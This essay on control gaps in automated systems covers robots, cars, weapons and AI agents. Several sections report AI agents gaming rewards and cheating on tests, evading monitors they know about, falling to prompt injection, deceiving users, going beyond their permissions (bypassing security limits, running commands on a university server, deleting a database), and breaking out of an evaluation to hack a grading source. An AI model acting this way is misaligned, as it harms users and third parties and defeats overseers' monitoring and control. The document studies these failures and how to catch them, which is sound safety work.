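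A new fault can also go unnoticed because Waymo combines crashes from all its software releases. Separating them by release would leave too few crashes in each group for a reliable comparison. The figures also don't count a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae. Waymo uses a separate set of pre-release tests, rather than this comparison, to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

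### Measuring who controls the outcome

Some systems depend on a person to catch what the machine misses. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) offers a way to estimate in advance how much that person will contribute. It uses "responsibility" to mean a person's causal contribution to the outcome, not blame.

Their measure uses entropy, the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Suppose software labels each object it detects as a target or not a target, and an officer then decides whether to attack. The officer's share is:

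share = uncertainty about the decision when we know the label ÷ uncertainty about the decision when we don't

Suppose the software labels half of the objects as targets. If the officer always follows the label, we can predict every decision from it, so no uncertainty remains and the officer's share is 0. If the officer departs from the label one time in ten, whichever label it is, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain from the original 1 bit, and the share is 0.47. If the officer's decisions have no connection with the labels, the share is 1.

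Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon system. They assumed that the officer was perfectly rational, knew how accurate the software was, had information that the software lacked and faced no time pressure. Even so, once the software was more than twice as good as the officer at distinguishing targets from other objects, the officer's share fell below 20 per cent. The calculation was the same whether the officer had to approve each attack or could only stop it. A designer counting on the officer to correct the software could learn from this, before anyone used the weapon, that the officer would seldom change the outcome.

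The share measures a person's causal control, so it can reveal that they have too little influence but not whether they use their influence well. An officer with a low share may be right to trust excellent software. A high share isn't always a good sign either, since an officer who ignored the software and tossed a coin would have a share of 1.

A later version partly fixes this. For a single past decision, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, also calculate how reasonable the person's choice was, given the information available then. But they judge this by how good or bad the person considers each outcome, so they could rate an officer's choice as reasonable even if the officer cared nothing for civilians.

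A measure for robots and vehicles instead counts the moves that one agent leaves open to another. In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) compare what an agent did with what people would expect it to do. If the woman in the road would have four safe moves with the ramp clear but has three with the robot on it, the robot has reduced her options by a quarter.

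The result depends heavily on the expected behaviour. In their simulations, George and colleagues define this as staying still, so a robot parked on the ramp is behaving as expected and scores zero. To detect the problem, testers would have to make clearing the ramp the expected behaviour, which requires already knowing that someone might need the ramp. The measure also gives every lost move the same weight, though losing the only way out of traffic is much worse than losing a choice between two stretches of pavement.

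The measure's most useful feature is that it can be applied to groups. Suppose two robots stand one behind the other on the ramp. If either moved away, the other would still block it, so each scores zero on its own, even though together they block the woman's way onto the pavement. A company that tested its robots one at a time could miss this. George and colleagues found that such group effects were strongest when agents crossed a junction aggressively and close together, although their agents moved on a simple grid and did not react to one another.

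### Does a car respond to the right reasons?

A car that rarely crashes may still ignore reasons it should respond to, if ignoring them seldom causes a crash. Developers can test its responses more directly by comparing them with those of a good driver. Waymo uses a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the danger. This model is closer to Britain's "careful and competent" driver than the average motorist is. Waymo can compare how its car and the modelled driver would respond to a developing collision, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

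Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. A car that doesn't speed or run red lights will not start many of these situations, so the second result is better evidence of how the software responds to danger.

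Both methods cover only one kind of reason, an approaching collision. People have other reasons that affect how a car should drive. For example, a cyclist may feel threatened by a car that passes legally but very close, and a passenger may need to reach a hospital. A fuller score would require a list of such reasons, how the car should respond to each, and enough paired scenarios to check each one separately.

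Testers could have a car approach a school bus once with the bus's red lights flashing and once with them off. The length of each scenario also matters. Many of Waymo's cars stopped for the flashing lights and then drove on too early, so a test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have counted these failures as successes.

### Counting how often AI agents cheat

Developers can run an AI agent through the same task thousands of times, so they can measure its failure rate much faster than they could measure a car's. The security company Gray Swan publishes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that measure such failures. One of them measures "reward hacking", in which an agent exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing its task.

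iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat each day. At the rates in the test, if each model had 20 chances a day, Astra would cheat about once every six days, Fable almost once a day, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 13 times a day. Whether this is a control gap depends on the work. A faked result in a practice exercise may do no harm, but one in a safety test of a bridge could be very dangerous.

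Another of the benchmarks covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. This resembles the second half of a paired test, since a stranger's hidden text gives the agent no reason to change what it is doing. iAfrica reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent.

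The figures for cheating depend on which scenarios the testers choose. In CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most honest model but cheated 11 per cent of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. That was nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's test. CheatBench's next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39 per cent of the time. The four best models in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI, but no OpenAI model was in CheatBench's top two. Repeating 25 scenarios many times gives a precise rate for those scenarios, but does not make them more representative of an agent's other work.

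Testers may also fail to notice cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes using a language model to read records of what agents thought and did. The institute checked this monitor against examples of cheating that people had found, but warns that it may still miss some, so the true rates could be higher. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a similar warning about its own transcript reviews, although people confirmed each case of successful cheating it reported.

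Missed cases are a particular problem if agents learn to hide them. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that some models are aware of being monitored and that training can reward them for evading the monitor. A low rate of detected cases would then partly reflect how well agents hide them. Testers can check for this by giving an agent the same task with and without signs that someone is watching.

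Mazeika also said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. If an agent cheats only without the instruction, it can evidently do the task honestly, or at least leave it unfinished. It lacked sensitivity to a reason that most people would not need spelled out. An owner can add the missing instruction today, but the agent may have the same trouble with the next reason that nobody mentions.

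### Near misses and monitoring in use

No set of tests will cover everything, so the people running a system also have to monitor it in use. They can learn much faster from near misses than from accidents. The delivery fleet could expect about one injury every seven years but 146 blocked ramps a year, so a company that recorded the blocked ramps would have about 12 to study after a month.

A robot cannot report a reason for waiting that it does not recognise. If it mistakes a woman in a wheelchair for a bollard, its log records an ordinary wait beside a fixed obstacle. The company would discover that the robot was blocking people only if it reviewed the video, or if people had an easy way to complain and someone read the complaints. For the same reason, an AI agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a record of its actions.

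METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents exceeded what their users wanted, deceived them, or did both. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. But no agent in the catalogue disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. That conclusion is reasonable for these cases but may be too optimistic about agents in general, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

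American reporting rules for autonomous cars provide only part of what regulators need. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS, so outsiders can't calculate how often the other companies' cars crash per mile. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the system would not be good enough for continuous monitoring if fleets grew much larger. *Rise of the machines*, a study whose researchers had to read and classify the crash reports themselves, describes this method as unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. The rules also mainly cover collisions. For warning of a control gap, a regulator would need mileage and reports of hard braking, remote workers correcting a car, and traffic violations that hurt nobody.

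### Reasons that nobody thought to test

These methods all need someone to decide what to look for. Testers choose which facts to change, statisticians choose which crashes to count, and a monitor flags behaviour its designers described. *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (Kuilman, 2025) argues that a designer is very unlikely to know every relevant detail, value and affected person in advance. This is a particular problem for tracking because designers can only build a system to respond to reasons that somebody has identified as relevant, or to patterns in its training that happen to match those reasons.

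Repeating the same kind of trial does not reveal a problem that occurs only under other conditions. If the delivery company had tested its robots a million times with walking pedestrians, it would have had a very precise estimate of the failure rate for walking pedestrians, but none for wheelchair users. Testers can reduce the risk of missing such a problem by randomly varying many conditions, including ones that seem unimportant, and by asking people with different needs to judge the robot's behaviour. A wheelchair user who watched a video of a robot waiting on a ramp would probably notice at once that it was in the way, although the engineers had seen the same behaviour many times and thought the robot was waiting safely for traffic.

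Kuilman suggests giving people ways to contest a system throughout its life, so that their views on what is relevant can change how it works. Emily Ackerman's complaint in Pittsburgh had this effect without any formal procedure, but only after a robot had left her in the road. Starship could have learned about the problem with the ramps beforehand by inviting wheelchair users to try crossing in front of its robots in a closed-off street.

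## How can engineering and rules close a control gap?

A company that knows its system has a control gap can either give the system more control or reduce how much it needs. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe two ways of doing each, and all four could in principle help the delivery robot that waits on kerb ramps.

| Method | Effect | What it would mean for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | More control | The robot understands that the woman needs the ramp and moves for that reason |
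| Human control | More control | A worker at a remote desk sees her on camera and moves the robot |
| Safety engineering | Less control needed | The software never lets the robot wait on a ramp |
| Social control | Less control needed | The city bans the robots from crossings with fast traffic |

Nobody knows how to make a delivery robot a moral agent, and human control works only if the worker overseeing it has enough time and information. For now, engineers and rule-makers have to do much of the practical work of closing the control gap.

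The most obvious repair, teaching the robot to recognise wheelchairs, could belong on either side of the scheme. If a software update makes the robot move for anyone who approaches, it emulates guidance control better. If the update instead bans waiting on ramps, the robot needs less control, because it no longer has to recognise who is coming. Either update would have helped the woman at the crossing, but only the first would make the robot move if she later needed to leave the road by a sloping garage entrance that is not on the company's map of ramps.

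The scheme also covers organisations. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest aligning members' roles better so that information reaches the people who need it. The delivery company with the unread inbox could make one employee responsible for reading complaints about ramps and passing them to the engineers.

A measure closes a control gap if it lowers the risk to other people to an acceptable level. Some measures only appear to do this. A measure moves the gap if it shifts the danger to different people or to another part of the system. It hides the gap if it reduces only the signs of danger, for example if a company makes its complaint form harder to find.

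### Barriers before and after an accident

Safety engineers put barriers around a machine or its work. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish proactive barriers, which prevent an undesirable event, from reactive barriers, which limit the damage afterwards. As a proactive barrier, a construction company can put radio tags in safety helmets so that sensors at the entrance to a hazardous area detect whether people are wearing their helmets. Software that caps the financial risk an employee can take is also proactive. A backup generator is reactive because it limits the consequences of a power cut.

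For the delivery robot, a ban on waiting on ramps would be a proactive barrier. A reactive barrier could be a timer that makes the robot back away if it has stood on a ramp for five seconds with something in front of it.

Without either barrier, the invented fleet blocks a ramp 146 times a year, and one blocking in 1,000 causes an injury. The acceptable limit was 0.05 injuries a year. Suppose the ban works at the 80 per cent of ramps that are on the company's map, and the timer halves the chance that a blocking leads to an injury. The expected injuries per year are then:

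- with the ban alone, 146 × 0.2 × 0.001 ≈ 0.029
- with the timer alone, 146 × 0.0005 = 0.073
- with both, 146 × 0.2 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.015

The last figure assumes that the timer works just as well at the ramps the ban misses. If the timer uses the same map to identify ramps, it will never start at those ramps. Expected injuries with both barriers would then be 0.029 a year, so adding the timer to the ban would not reduce them.

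AI developers also combine barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes containing models during research, then testing and monitoring them when staff use them, and adding protection against misuse when the public uses them. These barriers are most useful if they have different weaknesses. A monitor and a containment system that run on the same server could both fail if an agent took over that server.

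A barrier can also operate when there is good reason for it not to. Boeing's MCAS was a barrier against flying at too steep an angle, and Uber's one-second delay was one against needless braking, but both also operated in situations where they were dangerous. A ban on waiting on ramps is far less dangerous, but the robot still has to wait somewhere. If it waits on the textured paving that guides blind pedestrians, the ban has moved the control gap from one group of disabled people to another.

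### Limits on speed, place and permissions

A lower speed limit can make up for slow recognition. The distance a car needs to brake to a stop is:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

After the Tempe crash, in which the software recognised the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds ahead, Uber lowered its test cars' top speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. At 45 mph, a car travels 24 metres in 1.2 seconds but needs about 29 metres to stop, assuming it slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is realistic on a dry road. At 25 mph, it travels 13 metres in that time and needs only 9 metres to stop, so it could avoid the collision if it braked immediately, even with software that was just as slow to recognise the danger.

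The same limit would not help the woman at the ramp, because the delivery robot is dangerous when it stands still. A slower robot might even take longer to get out of her way.

Limits on where a machine can go keep it away from people it might harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of drones that must stay a certain distance from built-up areas. Suppose a tenth of the city's ramps are beside fast roads and account for 70 per cent of the injuries expected from the delivery robots. Closing those ramps to the robots would cut expected injuries from 0.146 to 0.044 a year, which is within the limit. But if the robots detoured over other ramps, some of the risk would move there.

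People who live beyond the fast roads would also lose their deliveries under the ban. Some of them may use wheelchairs themselves and order groceries because the shop is hard to reach. A temporary ban seems reasonable while the company repairs its software, but a permanent one would deprive these residents of deliveries because of a fault the company could have fixed.

For a software agent, the equivalent of a fence is a limit on permissions. Under Microsoft's draft code, its AI models should follow the principle of minimum privilege, using only the access they need for an authorised task, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). It is safer still for the owner to withhold unnecessary access, as Replit could have done with the live database.

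Permissions fail if an agent can get around them, as Claude did when it ran commands on a university's server. In October 2026, three US agencies, including the standards institute NIST, published voluntary guidance on such incidents. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

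Three months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI agents had broken out of an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that they got out by exploiting weaknesses in shared research infrastructure. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented the attack, but that more capable agents will require better ones. The claim about known methods is plausible, but it is a judgement made after the event, not the result of testing them.

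Tight permissions also make an agent less useful. Without permission to decline meetings, the professor's AI secretary could not turn away her students, but she would have to answer every request herself. Baum and colleagues want her to set out her commitments in advance as part of a "normative agenda", which also includes conditions under which the agent must hand a decision to a person. For example, the secretary could have to ask the professor before refusing more than two students in a week. In the week when it declined seven students, five of those decisions would have gone to her.

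Baum and colleagues identify four points at which such an agenda can fail. The professor may leave out a commitment, the system may translate a commitment into the wrong instruction, the agent may not comply, or the professor may miss the problem in her later inspection. Omission is a particular danger because an AI agent may need someone to spell out the department's values, which a human assistant can pick up from colleagues.

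### Fallback manoeuvres and stop commands

A fallback manoeuvre is what a system does when it cannot safely carry on, and the right one depends on the situation. Standing still is often the cautious choice, and the Cruise robotaxi should have stayed still while a woman was underneath it. The delivery robot's mistake, however, is to stand still. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so the redesigned MCAS stays inactive when its sensors disagree and leaves the flying to the pilots.

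A machine often needs a fallback because it does not understand its situation, but the right fallback depends on that situation. Engineers can reduce this problem by choosing a fallback that requires little information. For example, a delivery robot that cannot identify what is in front of it could slowly retrace the last metre of its route, which was clear a few seconds earlier. It would still need a rear sensor to detect anyone who had stepped behind it.

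Stopping halfway can also cause trouble for a software agent. An interrupted file transfer might leave half of a company's records in one place and half in another. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a test scenario in which a model should stop a transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative. That is sensible, because reversing them would be another unauthorised action and could delete the only good copy.

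People may also need to stop a system that does not stop itself. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The central system is also designed to halt the models' output if it breaks down, so that they do not keep running without it. Many lorries have brakes that work the same way, engaging when they lose air pressure.

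As CIOL points out, the 35 seconds begin when the system receives the instruction, not when the problem starts. Suppose an agent takes ten actions a second, and it takes ten minutes for a monitor to raise the alarm and someone to decide to stop the job. The agent will have taken 6,000 actions by then and can take up to 350 more before it stops. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero, as OpenAI wants to do, would prevent less than 6 per cent of these actions. Detecting the problem a minute sooner would prevent 600.

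Even an instant stop would not have helped with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic discovered it only after 72 days. A stop command also cannot undo the deletion of a database. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system to end jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms, so we cannot tell how much harm the system has prevented.

A stop command also needs to leave the machine somewhere safe. If the delivery company froze its whole fleet in an emergency, any robot on a ramp would stay there.

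### Licences and certificates

Social control changes the circumstances in which a machine operates. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks count self-regulation and legal restrictions as social control, which can cover a machine from design to decommissioning. In one of their examples, an online casino must get a certificate from a security testing company, which checks that customers' financial and personal information is safe.

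A city could license the delivery robots on condition that they pass the 440-run ramp test and that the company reports every blocked ramp. The licence would give the company a reason to make engineering improvements it might otherwise put off. But the city must be willing to withdraw the licence if the company breaks the conditions, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits.

A certificate can hide a gap if the system changes after the test. The school bus fault that led to a Waymo recall, for example, arose from a software update, so any certificate based on the previous version would have been out of date. Regulators could require a full new test when an update affects how the system recognises people or decides to move, and a shorter test for other changes. This would be more practical than a full test after every update, which would delay repairs.

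AI developers often have to judge their own systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI treats safety cases as a long-term aim because AI models are harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants.

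The US guidance similarly says that developers should start or resume a run only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment, but those leaders may be under commercial pressure to continue. The independent external auditors it recommends could help, but the guidance is voluntary.

Laws can add further requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Outsiders can check the company against this framework, but a company can comply with the law and still have a dangerous model if the law sets the wrong standard.

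Regulators' definition of an incident can also leave out part of the problem. According to The National Law Review, the US guidance does not count an agent's action as a "control incident" if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. This helps to distinguish attacks on an agent from cases where it departs from its task on its own. But a developer that counted only control incidents would omit a case where an agent deleted its owner's records on an attacker's instructions, even though the owner would still lose the records.

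An executive at the security company Mitiga also criticises the guidance in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, because it addresses organisations that train, evaluate or deploy agents, while by the executive's account about half of the recent incidents reached an outside party. The executive recommends that organisations keep their own logs where agents cannot alter them. Mitiga has an interest in recommending this, but the advice is sound, since the university whose server Claude exploited could not rely on Anthropic to notice.

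### Can a company code make a model stop?

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models in September 2026. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task rather than break one of the rules to complete it. The code also forbids models to resist correction or shutdown. It takes precedence over the policies of the business using the model, which take precedence over the user's instructions. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that any breach of the code would count as a failure, to address the concern that AI can go to dangerous lengths to complete a task.

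This rule responds directly to the kind of persistence that led Claude to bypass fees and security limits. But a model can only obey it if it can tell a restriction from an ordinary obstacle, such as a broken link. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions not to submit anything destructive, and it still sent the police a false tip. A code can set out which reasons matter, but the model may still fail to recognise them in a new situation.

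A model can also cause harm by failing a task. If it mistakes a faulty form for a restriction and gives up on booking a medical appointment, the patient may go without treatment. Help Net Security reports that, under the code, models should weigh the risk of enabling harm against the risk of refusing legitimate requests unnecessarily. InfoCom reports that Microsoft accepts it may have to sacrifice some generality, autonomy or capability for control.

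There is no evidence yet that the code reduces harm, because Microsoft has not trained its current models on it. The company expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. It is also preparing tests of 15 basic behaviours, but InfoCom reports that the published examples are synthetic conversations. A model could give the right answers in these conversations but behave differently when moving real files.

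### Testing whether a measure works

The strongest evidence that a barrier works comes from tests that repeat a dangerous situation with the barrier in place. Volvo did this when it simulated the Tempe crash with its emergency braking active, although the simulations assumed perfect sensors. AI developers have published little evidence of this kind about agents' permissions and stop commands.

The delivery company could test its ban on robots waiting on ramps by introducing it in a random half of its fleet for three months. The robots without the ban would block about 18 ramps. If the ban worked at 80 per cent of ramps, the robots with it would block about four. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, whereas comparing injuries would take decades. The company should also count blocked doorways, obstructed guide paving and failed deliveries, in case the ban merely moves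 the problem to other people.

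## Can human operators supply the missing control?

A human operator can close a machine's control gap by recognising a reason that the machine misses and acting on it in time. To move the delivery robot off the ramp, a remote worker would have to be watching the right camera, realise that the robot would not move by itself, and send a command before the lights changed.

The invented fleet blocks ramps 146 times a year, but its risk limit allows only 50. If clearing a ramp promptly removes the danger, the workers would have to clear at least 96 of the 146, or about two-thirds, to close the control gap. Clearing half would halve the risk but leave 73 blockages a year, which is still over the limit.

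### Why being in the loop is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give three reasons why the presence of a human does not guarantee meaningful human control. The person may be able to influence only a part of the process with little moral importance. They may significantly affect the outcome without understanding what the machine can do. And a law can make someone liable without giving them any more control. Some civil liability requires only simple causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

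People also disagree about whether the operator has to be present at all. Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that commanders can keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control from a distance is possible, but doubt that the current procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who says a general would have to consider, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular area, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general may be unable to judge all this even when a procedure requires it.

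The tracing condition addresses this problem by requiring the same person to be able to understand both the system and their own accountability for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know that it sometimes mistakes civilians for soldiers, but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but don't know about the mistakes. Even though everyone means well, nobody meets both parts of the condition, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

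Responsibility can be traced back to an earlier decision. Van den Hoven's example is an airline pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system, which pilots normally obey in a split-second emergency. A pilot who could have checked beforehand whether the system would let him do what he ought to do, but didn't bother, may be responsible for a collision that he could no longer prevent. If the designers made the check impossible, they may be responsible. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

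Tracking and tracing detect different defects. The delivery company's engineers might understand their robot perfectly and accept responsibility for it while it goes on blocking ramps, which satisfies tracing but not tracking. A system that responded well to every reason, but that nobody understood, would satisfy tracking but not tracing, and nobody would be ready to step in when its circumstances changed.

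### Proximal and distal reasons

Even one person's reasons can favor different actions by a machine. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, examine this in dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or software can drive. In a passage from the article quoted by Veluwenkamp (2022), a car is about to steer right. The driver may want to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day, all of which explain the turn. These reasons range from the most proximal, leaving the motorway, to the most distal, doing well at work.

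Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a simple rule for such a car: it should respond to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, retells their example of Lucy, who is on her way home and wants to drive manually. The car lets her, but it takes back control a few minutes later when its sensors detect an obstruction and she is not slowing down.

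In this example, the software corrects the operator to serve her own plan to get home safely. A car can therefore be under more meaningful human control when it overrules its driver than when it obeys her. The rule is only an illustration and would sometimes give the wrong result. If Lucy felt sick and wanted to stop, the car might drive on because her plan to be home by ten would be the more distal reason. A usable rule would have to depend on how important each reason is as well as how distal.

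### Should a system follow what people want or what they ought to want?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe reasons in terms of intentions, plans and values. Veluwenkamp argues that this confuses motivating reasons with normative ones. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, typically a belief combined with a desire, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, if Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wants to stay dry and mistakenly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Both kinds can be proximal or distal, so the scale of distance does not determine which kind a machine should track.

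Veluwenkamp's argument for normative reasons starts from the theory of guidance control. A drug addict with irresistible desires acts on motivating reasons, but she cannot respond to the facts that count against taking the drug, such as the friends and the better life she could have. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would have the control that the theory says she lacks. Since meaningful human control is based on the same theory, a system should track normative reasons too.

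This creates a difficulty about responsibility, because supporters of the framework also use tracking to identify who is in control. Veluwenkamp sets out the argument in three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.

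An agent-neutral reason applies to everyone in the same circumstances. If I should visit my mother because she is *my* mother, the reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her only because it would produce happiness, the reason is neutral, and I would have just as much reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it equally. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are neutral. On their view, a car's operator and its designer have the same reasons to protect a pedestrian, so we cannot tell which of them is in control from the fact that the car tracks those reasons.

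Veluwenkamp considers three responses. Supporters could deny that all reasons are neutral, which would mean rejecting a popular family of moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they could no longer use the theory of guidance control to support their view. Or they could use tracking to govern the system's behavior and tracing alone to assign responsibility, which Veluwenkamp thinks is the most plausible option.

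Baum and colleagues offer another reply, based on roles. The professor has a reason to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, and a journalist who emails her does not have that reason. An AI secretary that responds to that reason is therefore tracking *her* reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that this restricts the framework to cases where someone has such a role. The reply works well for the secretary but less well for a car, since almost everyone has a reason not to run over a child. For finding control gaps, Veluwenkamp's third option seems simpler, because we can test whether the car stops for the child before we decide whose reason it was.

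Kozlovski objects that a system should sometimes follow a person's bad reasons. A gambling addict tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he plans to lose his child's college fund. He has strong normative reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Siebert and colleagues have proposed a possible solution, a "moral operational design domain", which would set moral boundaries on what the system considers. For example, a car could refuse to drive across a neighbour's flower bed without considering why its passenger wants to go somewhere. Veluwenkamp could also reply that people have a normative claim to run their own lives, which gives the car a good reason to obey.

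### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski's main concern is that normative reasons often do not determine a single best action. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they aren't equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually does not. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and argues that more data or computing power would not remove it.

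Suppose an army officer has to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages. Negotiation might be fairer, but punishment might deter others, and reasonable officers could disagree about which to choose. Software could score each consideration and add up the scores, but Kozlovski thinks this would imply a common unit of measurement that doesn't exist. The same problem would arise if Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale gave every reason a numerical value.

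This matters to an operator who has to explain a decision. If software recommends giving an organ to patient A and cites A's age, the doctor still cannot explain why A's age outweighed the reasons to choose patient B. Kozlovski mentions several responses without settling on one. Designers could adopt one precise interpretation of a vague standard, people could commit to an option and so give themselves a new reason for it, or the software could decline to recommend anything. Declining would leave the choice with the doctor but might make the software useless if such cases were common.

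The problem is less serious for a control gap than it first appears, because a system can rule out the unacceptable options without ranking the acceptable ones. Choosing either of two acceptable patients does not in itself expose anyone to an unacceptable risk. But software that resolved every close case in the same direction could disadvantage a whole group. If it favoured the younger patient in 100 close cases, each choice would be defensible, but together they would amount to a policy that nobody had approved.

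### What happens when people watch machines

An operator who knows the right reasons still has to notice when the machine ignores them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because a machine can do it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine. If the machine decides faster than people can and considers more factors, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. Even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Their skills also fade with disuse, so they may be out of practice when they have to take over.

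Operators can also become complacent. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. For some people the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at catching missed faults. When monitoring was the only task, people caught faults efficiently with either system, so the other tasks seem to have been part of the problem.

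Watching the road may not be enough either. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a highly reliable self-driving car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car then approached a stationary vehicle or a large bag and did not avoid it. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object. Many had apparently expected the car to avoid it. A camera that sounds a chime when a driver looks away, like the one Uber installed after the Tempe crash, would not have detected this problem.

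A driver also needs time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.5 seconds for those who had been monitoring the car and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7. People can react faster in an emergency, but a designer who allows only for the median driver leaves half of drivers too little time. The NTSB's hypothetical attentive operator in Tempe would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond.

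These experiments concern driving and simulated flight, so the numbers do not transfer directly to people who supervise AI agents. But the data analysts who adopted an agent's preferred method 86 per cent of the time did not have to make split-second decisions, which suggests that more time does not guarantee independent judgement.

Making a machine more reliable can therefore make its operator less effective, and a small improvement can do more harm than good. Suppose the delivery fleet blocks 146 ramps a year and workers catch 90 per cent of them, leaving about 15 uncorrected. If the engineers halve the blockings to 73 but the workers relax and catch only half, about 37 go uncorrected and the fleet is more dangerous than before. A very large improvement can make up for the lost attention. If the engineers instead cut blockings by nine-tenths, to about 15, only about 7 go uncorrected even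 with the less attentive workers.

Designers can reduce the problem by giving operators a real part of the task. A remote worker who regularly guides robots through difficult crossings would stay in practice and learn how the robots fail. The company could also stage blocked ramps at unannounced times and measure whether workers clear the required two-thirds, since having a supervisor in place does not show that they can.

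### Operators who absorb the blame

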